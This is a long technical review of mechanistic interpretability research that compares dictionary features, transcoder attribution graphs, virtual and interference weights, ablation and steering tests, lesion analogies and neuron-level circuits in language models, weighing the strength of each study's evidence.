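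On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama pass the check for the tokens they promote. In the Gemma models, this share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama, it climbs from almost nothing to over 50% in the last layer, while the share of features that pass for the tokens that activate them starts high and is negligible after the first third of the layers. This difference between the models fits their architectures, since Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses a separate matrix for each.

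The pattern over depth is more robust than the averages, which depend heavily on the cutoffs. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduces the share in Gemma 2 9B from 51% to 10% but hardly changes the pattern over depth. A language model's judgments of the token lists agreed well with the classification (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model was given only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so agreement would probably be lower on a random sample.

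Next, they tested whether the weights predict what a feature does. For up to 100 semantic features per layer, they ran the model on the prompt that activates the feature most and removed the feature's contribution. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the non-semantic feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

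This is good evidence that the predicted effects are real, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The test measured only the token that the semantic feature promotes, although that feature also had a much larger effect on the whole next-token distribution. The two features were matched on the length of their directions but not on the strength of their activations. The comparison feature was probably often less active, since the prompts were those that most activated the semantic feature.

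The attention results suggest that some features have roles that a label based on text could easily miss. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give over 95% of its attention to ten other features. Query specialists make up 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama. Key hubs, which attract a lot of attention from at least ten features, are much rarer, at 3%, 6% and under 1% respectively. Removing a query specialist typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing its matched feature did. Removing a key hub typically changed it at least 9 times as much.

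In the Gemma models, the number of specialists also goes up and down every two layers, matching the way these models alternate between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate this way and doesn't show the pattern. The exact percentages mean less, because the calculation makes each feature compete with the entire dictionary, while a real prompt activates only a small part of it. The calculation also covers only the next layer, so it misses features that later layers use.

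Liu and Deng don't compare labels and weights feature by feature, so they don't report how often the two contradict each other. The nearest figure is that about three-quarters of features don't directly promote any coherent group of tokens. That doesn't in itself contradict their labels, because a feature labelled "French text" in a middle layer can work through later layers. But a feature's encoder and decoder can also point in different directions. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B, falling to around 0.55 in early layers, and Llama's average is well below Gemma's. A label drawn from activating passages describes what the encoder responds to, which can differ from what the decoder adds to the model's activations.

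### A substitute model with readable connections

The input-dependent paths through neurons make it hard to trace one feature's effect on another. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed that connections through MLPs then split into a factor that depends on the input and one that doesn't, as in the formula for virtual weights.

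Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built complete substitute models this way at Anthropic. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder direction for each MLP whose output it helps to predict. Its virtual weight therefore includes everything it has written before the later feature reads the stream:

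$$V_{ij} = e_j\cdot\sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j-1} d_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which the two features read, and $d_i^{(\ell)}$ is what feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$.

When transcoder features replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score. Errors in early layers affect later ones, and a substitute that gives a different answer half the time isn't much use for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer substitute for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values, and add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed.

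The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the active features contributed to one answer. The strength of a line between two features is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its total connection to the later one, including paths through the fixed attention patterns. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features for saying D, A and G in the right positions. Researchers usually have to prune the graph before they can read it, since even a short prompt can produce millions of lines.

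The missing parts appear in the graph as error nodes. They have lines going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains them. The substitute gives exactly the original output only because its builders added these errors to it. Suppose that an MLP computes $x^2$, and its transcoder predicts $2x$. At $x = 3$, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error node supplies 3. If $x$ changes to 4 and the error stays at 3, the MLP gives 16, but the substitute gives 8 + 3 = 11. A perfect match on the original prompt therefore doesn't show that the two models work the same way.

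Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation a researcher wants to see. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for password-stealing software, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it also can't explain them. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In simpler models, certain attention heads are known to attend to the token that followed the previous "Aunt".

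### Whose wiring diagram it is

Ameisen and colleagues write that virtual weights let them estimate a "connectome" of the replacement model, but that the original model doesn't necessarily use the same algorithms. The same caution applies to a published map with a "structural connectome", such as NeuroCogMap, if its connections come from replacement components. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result.

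*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which the model's actual computation is known. A two-layer model receives four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the link between the real model's layers stops it from computing the answer, so the transcoder's diagram leaves out a step that the model needs.

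The training penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder directions. A feature that writes to one layer with length 1 has a combined length of 1. If it writes to four layers with length 1 each, the combined length is √4 = 2, not 4. Writing to more layers can therefore add less to the penalty than activating new features there.

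Something similar may happen in larger models. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain into features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the original model really alternates between Copenhagen and Denmark features, as the per-layer graph suggests, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism. The per-layer transcoders are also substitutes for parts of the original model, so their longer chain doesn't prove that the original works this way.

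A better test is to disturb the substitute and the original in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew significantly over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they removed features from the original model one at a time. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting mechanisms, especially across only a few layers, but they are too unreliable to serve as wiring diagrams without further checks.

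### A replication on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a substitute with a mechanism that other researchers had already studied in the original model. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a year later than 1711. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

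Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and made an attribution graph for this prompt. The team then took the most influential features and varied the starting year, to see how each one's direct contribution to the possible answers changed. Many of the features were clearly relevant, and the method found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the mechanism looked messier than the one made of neurons, and the passages that activated a feature often suggested a different job from its contribution to the output:

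| Feature | Passages that activate it most | Direct contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals | Promotes large numbers, especially above 60, largely regardless of the starting year |
| 349410 | Text just before numbers under 30, in many contexts | Is active only for the starting year 11, and promotes numbers near 11 |
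| 399423 | The middle of contrasting pairs, such as "and" in "pros and cons" | Promotes even numbers after odd starting years |

The first feature shows most clearly how a label can mislead. Its passages suggest that it compares years, but it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Several such features may produce the comparison together, and Goodfire suspects that some of the mismatch comes from examining each one in isolation. The team also chose the features from a single prompt, so averaging over many prompts might give clearer results. It is unclear how much of the messiness comes from GPT-2 and how much from the transcoder.

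Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with arithmetic. They concluded from passages of text that one feature represented sums ending in 5, because such numbers came next. It actually represented the step before, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could see this because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but few topics have a complete list of inputs like this. The virtual weights between the features active on these sums also made sense, with features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feeding into features for saying a number that ends in 5.

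### Interference weights

Ameisen and colleagues found most virtual weights outside arithmetic difficult to understand. One reason is superposition. When features' directions overlap, writing along one also affects features that read along the others, even if the connection isn't useful to the model. Researchers call these spurious connections interference weights.

Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a later layer only has to read each one back. If each reader uses the same direction as its feature, the virtual weight from a feature to its own reader is 1, and its virtual weight to each of the other two readers is cos 120° = −0.5. The task needs only three of the model's nine connections, and the other six are interference.

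In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. But in a more realistic toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't separate them.

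Pairs like C and D seem to be common in real dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the virtual weights of 1,000 features in the 18-layer model and checked about 150 million tokens for co-activation. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The useful occasions might be missing from the sample, so they treat this as suggestive. To filter out such connections, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

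$$V_{ij}\times\frac{\text{average of } f_i f_j}{\text{average of } f_j}$$

This gives a score of zero to both pairs in the invented example, because A and B have no virtual weight and C and D are never active together. In the 18-layer model, it made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. But it can give a high score to a tiny virtual weight between features that are often active together. And if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the score is zero even though the connection has an effect. The filtered map also depends on the sample of text, which using the weights was meant to avoid.

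*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured whether individual connections improve the model's predictions. The one-layer transformer it studied has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to the outputs promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This connection involves no dictionary feature, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the error. Virtual weights between the pieces found by parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights instead of its activations, would have similar interference.

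Whether a map should include such a connection depends on what the map is for. The connection is a real product of the model's weights, and interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when they study a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. An auditor who cares about how the model behaves on untested inputs has good reason to keep the connection in the map.

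Even without interference, researchers would have a great many connections to interpret. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms). But in a random sample, nearly half the weights helped at least slightly on average. Keeping only the weights with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem. They expect that with better units, researchers could discard the vast majority of connections, so the number they can discard would also help them recognise better units.

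## Checking what happens when a feature is removed or strengthened

Virtual weights describe what a feature could do to the parts of the model that read it. To find out what it does on an actual input, researchers change the feature while the model runs and check the effect on the output.

### How to run the test

Ablation and steering use the same calculation, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take from the Claude 3 Sonnet work by Templeton's group. The dictionary encodes the activation $x$, and the researchers replace the activation of one feature, $f_i$, with a value $\alpha$ of their choice. The decoder rebuilds the vector, and the researchers add back the reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. The new activation is

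$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it high steers the model. In the first two-number example, the activation was (3.2, 3.9) and the third feature was active at 5.04 along (0.6, 0.8). Ablating that feature leaves (0.176, −0.132), and raising its value to 10 gives (6.176, 7.868). The other features no longer appear in the formula, so the test checks only this direction and not the rest of the dictionary.

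Leaving out the error term would spoil the comparison, because poor reconstruction would also change the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) sometimes handles this differently, by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it.

A careful test goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the feature by its label or activity, before looking at its effects.
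2. Choose the layer and the strength on one set of prompts, and measure the results on another.
3. Repeat the test with controls, such as random directions of the same length or other features that are active about as often and as strongly.
4. Measure the side effects as well as the intended effect. A model that mentions coffee in every sentence but can no longer answer a question has changed in more than one way.

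Hoang's team shows why the controls matter. In one of their tasks, the prompt gives Gemma 2 2B arbitrary rules, such as that any list containing "produce" and "smell" has the answer "find". The team removed nine features at once from a TopK dictionary, choosing ones that were active on at least 90% of such prompts. On prompts the model normally gets right, accuracy fell to 18%. When they instead removed nine other features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 94% over 20 different choices. Without that comparison, a reader couldn't tell whether accuracy fell because the model needed these nine features or because removing any nine similarly active features would lower it.

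Removing the chosen features hurt performance more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three kinds of dictionary, though the difference was sometimes small. For a ReLU dictionary and a copying task, accuracy was 95.7% without the chosen features and 98.3% without the controls.

### What a positive result shows

A result like this shows that the directions affect the output, and not only because of the size of the change. It doesn't show that the labels are right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, where a feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee". Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". With the feature strongly suppressed, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature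 seems to be about the token "coff". Someone who had tested it only on prompts about drinks would probably have concluded that the label was right.

The result also doesn't show that the direction is a part of the model. Suppose later layers respond in proportion to how far the activation moves along some direction. Moving it the same distance along a direction 30 degrees away has cos 30°, or 87%, of the effect, so that second direction will pass almost any test that the right one passes. Korznikov's group tested soft-frozen dictionaries, whose directions had to stay close to random ones, and found that they worked about as well for editing facts as fully trained dictionaries did.

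Ronge and colleagues were trying to replicate Anthropic's results with public dictionaries, and the basic effects did replicate. Some features with abstract labels also worked well, including one for regret and sadness that turned cheerful openings into gloomy stories. Others were less predictable:

| Feature label | Start of the text | Without steering | With steering, by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
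| Mentions of coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | 2: coffee |
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | 1: soccer; 2: tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | 5: coffee; 6: hot tea, then coffee; 8: the same, with the syntax starting to fail |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | 2, 5 and 10: American robin |

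Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect. Choosing a feature by its label was also difficult, because layer 18 alone has five features about coffee. Ronge's team wrote ten terms to suit each of the five labels, but the intended feature was the most active for only two of the five sets.

Ronge and colleagues describe these examples as illustrations, so they don't give a failure rate. Each result in the table is also a single continuation, generated with a fixed random seed. A small push in an arbitrary direction might also change baseball to soccer, so that result is weak evidence on its own. The coffin example is more convincing because the feature's activity and its effect both point to the same mistake in the label.

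### Detecting a property and changing it

Even when a label is right, the best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose that French text adds (2, 0) to an activation and dialogue adds (3, 3). There are four kinds of text:

- English narration gives (0, 0).
- French narration gives (2, 0).
- English dialogue gives (3, 3).
- French dialogue gives (5, 3).

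The first number alone is a bad detector of French because it is higher for English dialogue than for French narration. Subtracting the second number from the first always gives 2 for French and 0 for English, so the best detecting direction is (1, −1).

To turn English dialogue into French dialogue, though, we have to add (2, 0), which gives (5, 3). Adding (1, −1) gives (4, 2). The detector now reads 2, as it does for French, but the second number has fallen from 3 to 2, so the text has also become less like dialogue. This happens because the detector's direction points partly away from dialogue, which is also why the detector doesn't respond to dialogue. Steering can fail completely if the detector relies on a number that no later layer uses. The detector may then identify the property every time, even though steering along it has no effect.

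If the four kinds of text are equally common, a linear probe trained to recognise French will learn the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the average English activation from the average French one gives (2, 0). A dictionary feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ in the same way, and Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder direction as the better guide to what the feature represents.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured both abilities on the same 500 concepts, which they took from the labels of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appeared, whether the response followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which punishes side effects heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and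 1 give 1.5, and a zero on anything gives 0. These are the averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Detecting (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
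| Dictionary feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe was less than half as good at steering. (The toy example is exaggerated in one respect, since the difference between averages would be a poor detector there.) The two rows for dictionary features are more relevant to whether dictionaries work as maps. When Wu's team used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. The fact that a feature detects a concept accurately is therefore a poor reason to expect it to control the output.

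The low steering scores were due partly to the features' automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge were often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched the tags that users had given the posts to features that were active on them. They discarded tags with too few posts and features with little apparent influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with the features for several of the forums then scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

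This corrects the idea that dictionary features can't steer, though the full title's claim that they "can outperform simple baselines" overstates the correction. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, and prompting also improved with the new ones, so some of the gain probably comes from simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that on the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, which easier labels wouldn't fully explain. Dropping the filter for influence on the output also made only a modest difference. But their dictionaries have about 131,000 features each, so a good result for the 50 best matches is little evidence about a typical feature.

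### The same feature in different prompts

Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line. What later layers do with the change can depend on the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues designed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change each time. They scale each list of changes to length 1, call it $v_i$, and calculate the average similarity between different contexts:

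$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of contexts. $C$ is 1 if removing the feature always lowers the score of "France" and does nothing else, and 0 if it lowers a different token's score each time. When the effects don't share one direction, further tests check whether they lie along a line with opposite signs, form a few clusters, or span only a few dimensions.

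The team applied this to two groups of features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group came from an automatic search for features that could change which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough data, only 25 pushed the output in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions, and the tests could not identify any structure in most of the rest.

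The other group contained 239 features active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three had a consistent direction, although removing sets of features from this group had damaged the model's performance. That makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different tokens.

These results come from one layer of one small model, and the counts depend on the cutoffs. If they hold up more widely, they are a problem for steering, which needs a direction that has the same effect every time. They are less of a problem for the idea that features are parts of the model, because an attention head that copies words is certainly a part and would fail the same test for the same reason.

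### Lesions in a chip with known wiring

Ablating a feature to learn what it does follows the same reasoning neurologists have used since Paul Broca's work in the 1860s, when they infer the functions of brain areas from injuries. An injury can show that a person needs a brain area for a task, whereas a scan shows only that the area is active during the task. The evidence is especially persuasive when two injuries have opposite effects. If one injury stops people naming objects but leaves them able to repeat sounds, and a different injury does the reverse, the two abilities seem to depend on separate tissue.

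In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this reasoning on a system whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors whose connections had already been mapped. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

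Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need that job done in a way the damaged chip can't manage. The neurologists' reasoning would wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong part and a Space Invaders part. A fourth game would have produced a different set of apparently specialised transistors.

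The removals that made no difference are just as hard to interpret. A transistor may matter only in games that nobody tried. In other systems, either of two components may be able to do a job alone, so removing them one at a time will suggest that neither is involved.

The example is awkward for feature maps because the chip was an easy case. Jonas and Kording removed real parts completely, one at a time, and knew exactly where each part began and ended. They still got the functions wrong when they inferred them from the lesions. Ablating a feature has the same problem, and it is also uncertain whether the feature is a unit at all.

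### Language models damaged to imitate stroke

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues at the University of South Carolina used stroke patients to interpret damage to a language model. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), they argue that a century of lesion studies gives interpretability an outside standard, which it otherwise lacks.

The researchers separately damaged each of the 40 layers of Vicuna 13B, the language part of a model that also accepts images. In each layer, they picked a share of the weights at random and multiplied each by 1 plus a random number, so a weight of 0.5 with a draw of −0.4 would become 0.3. The damaged models then named pictures and completed sentences from tests that clinicians use with patients. The researchers sorted the mistakes by type, such as semantic errors (saying "goat" for a sheep) and phonemic errors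 (saying "sheeb").

Fridriksson's team also fitted a regression that estimates the damage to 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors. It used 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentences, and in the best-predicted region it explained 26% of the variance in patients left out of the fitting. The team then entered a damaged model's errors into the regression to get a hypothetical brain lesion, and compared this with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The hypothetical lesion matched that average better than it matched the average of five randomly chosen patients in 67% of naming conditions and 68% of sentence conditions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The typical improvement in correlation was small, about 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentences.

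This is weaker evidence about the model than it first appears. The regression predicts lesions from errors, and the researchers also chose the five patients by their errors. Any error profile within the patients' range should therefore tend to produce a predicted lesion like theirs, whether it came from a damaged model or a random number generator. The comparison doesn't use the location of the damage in the model. Fridriksson and colleagues caution that a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

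The results by layer are more relevant to anatomy. Semantic errors peaked with damage to roughly layers 8 to 20, and damage to the first five layers had less effect. The model also made far fewer phonemic errors than patients do, probably because it works with tokens and doesn't assemble words from sounds. These findings concern real parts of the model, although a whole layer is a very coarse part.

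*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) adds a control for the amount of damage. Targeted lesions to components associated with particular types of aphasia produced more systematic, aphasia-like errors than random lesions of the same size.

### Whether removal can identify a part

Removing a unit can't by itself turn a functional map into a structural one, because researchers can remove any direction. In the three-neuron layer that approximates x², the direction (1, 1, 1) passed an intervention test even though the model reads (1, 2, 2). Moves of the same length have an effect of 2.89 along (1, 1, 1) and 3 along (1, 2, 2), so an experiment on (1, 1, 1) alone would not reveal the better direction nearby.

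A systematic set of interventions can recover that layer's output weights exactly, since raising each neuron by 1 in turn changes the output by 1, 2 and 2. Interventions can also provide evidence for the connections between features on a map. If researchers change an earlier feature, hold everything else fixed and measure the change in the sum that activates a later one, they have measured the virtual weight between them. Both experiments provide structural evidence because they measure the model's weights, which researchers could have read directly. In a full model, later layers respond differently in different contexts, so no short list of experiments would settle which directions are special.

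Removal is more useful when the units on a map are already known to be real parts of the model. Neurons and attention heads are known to exist, so ablating one can help researchers learn what it does, although the microprocessor example is a reason to be cautious about even those conclusions.

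## Maps made from neurons, layers and weights instead

Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the model, and nobody has to train a second network to find it. Layers, attention heads and weight matrices are just as easy to locate. A map made from these parts uses units that exist in the model, though its makers can still group them badly or describe them wrongly. They also have to show that the units are readable enough to be worth mapping, and in 2026 several groups argued that neurons are.

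### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested neurons against dictionary features on a simple grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers estimate how much each unit contributes to the gap between the two scores, keep the units that contribute most, and set all the others to their average activation. If the gap survives, the units they kept are a good circuit for the task. They measure this as

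$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the gap in the full model, $m(C)$ is the gap with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap with every unit averaged. With invented gaps of 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also run the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving everything else alone, which should destroy the gap.

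Arora's team attributed neurons' poor results in earlier comparisons to two choices. Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, which aren't neurons and have no special status. Circuits made of those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons. The usual method for estimating contributions, integrated gradients, is also noisy in deep models, so the team replaced it with RelP, which holds the attention patterns, gates and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the prompt and needs only one backward pass through the model.

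With both changes, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two tokens twice) scored nearly perfectly on both tests, as well as circuits of the same size made from dictionary features. The team chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. Unlike a dictionary, neurons also leave no reconstruction error to explain.

In a harder test, the team asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. Choosing neurons by their labels makes a match more likely, so the steering results are better evidence. Changing the activations of five of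 the six groups (all but "state") changed the top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

Scaling a single neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on more than half of 50 questions of this kind.

The circuits are still so large that readable neurons don't yet provide a readable explanation. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness on the grammatical task, which was a choice between "is" and "are". They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and label the groups.

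### The case against superposition

Researchers had good reasons to doubt that individual neurons were interpretable. When Bricken's group rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's labelling project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks most of the field drew the wrong conclusion from results like these.

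His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B give very different numbers. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in gated MLPs can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, so each sign may need its own description.

Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Cammarata trained his improved version of the image network InceptionV1 in sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in smaller networks responded to broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

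He also rejects the example that introduced the idea. In 2019 he and Olah found an InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

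According to Cammarata, the seemingly arbitrary mixture of things a neuron detects is usually the result of its growth during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the beginning and end of this history would call the neuron polysemantic.

The history is informative when somebody has watched it happen. Otherwise the explanation is too flexible, because a patient observer can link almost any two topics through a chain of associations. The 90% estimate has a similar weakness, since it depends on who decides whether two jobs are related. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes with the threshold for counting weak activations, and he treats it as a broad indication. In one case his tool made the opposite error, attributing unrelated jobs to a neuron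 for the Titanic because it used only earlier text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

Superposition could also occur in only some parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, which has far more to carry than it has dimensions, but not among the neurons. Her main reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If she is right, finding directions in the residual stream still requires a dictionary or some other method, but the neurons that read and write those directions can be studied as they are.

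Evidence from older networks is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on the main directions of variation in the activations were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. Cammarata's claim that later architectural changes made neurons cleaner could account for this, but a unit with a definite location in the network still isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

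Even without superposition, neurons might not be the right units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can lie at right angles to one another without lining up with neurons. Suppose one feature adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons and another adds (1, −1). There are as many neurons as features and the features don't overlap, so this isn't superposition. Yet both neurons respond to both features, the first identically and the second with opposite signs.

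### How many neurons a token needs

Cammarata's essay presents a working hypothesis, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence for it. The Goodfire study examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

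Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest. On the invented scaling curve used earlier for reconstruction errors, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute, so whether the effect is modest depends on how it is measured. The result still supports studying strong activations first. Most of a neuron's influence comes when its activation is in roughly the top or bottom 3% of its range.

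Tigges's group then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted these patterns into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. Others have several, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Research agents wrote the neurons' descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

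- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model guessed the neuron's activations from the description, and the researchers substituted these guesses for the real values. At high activations this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a substitution could repair.
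- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

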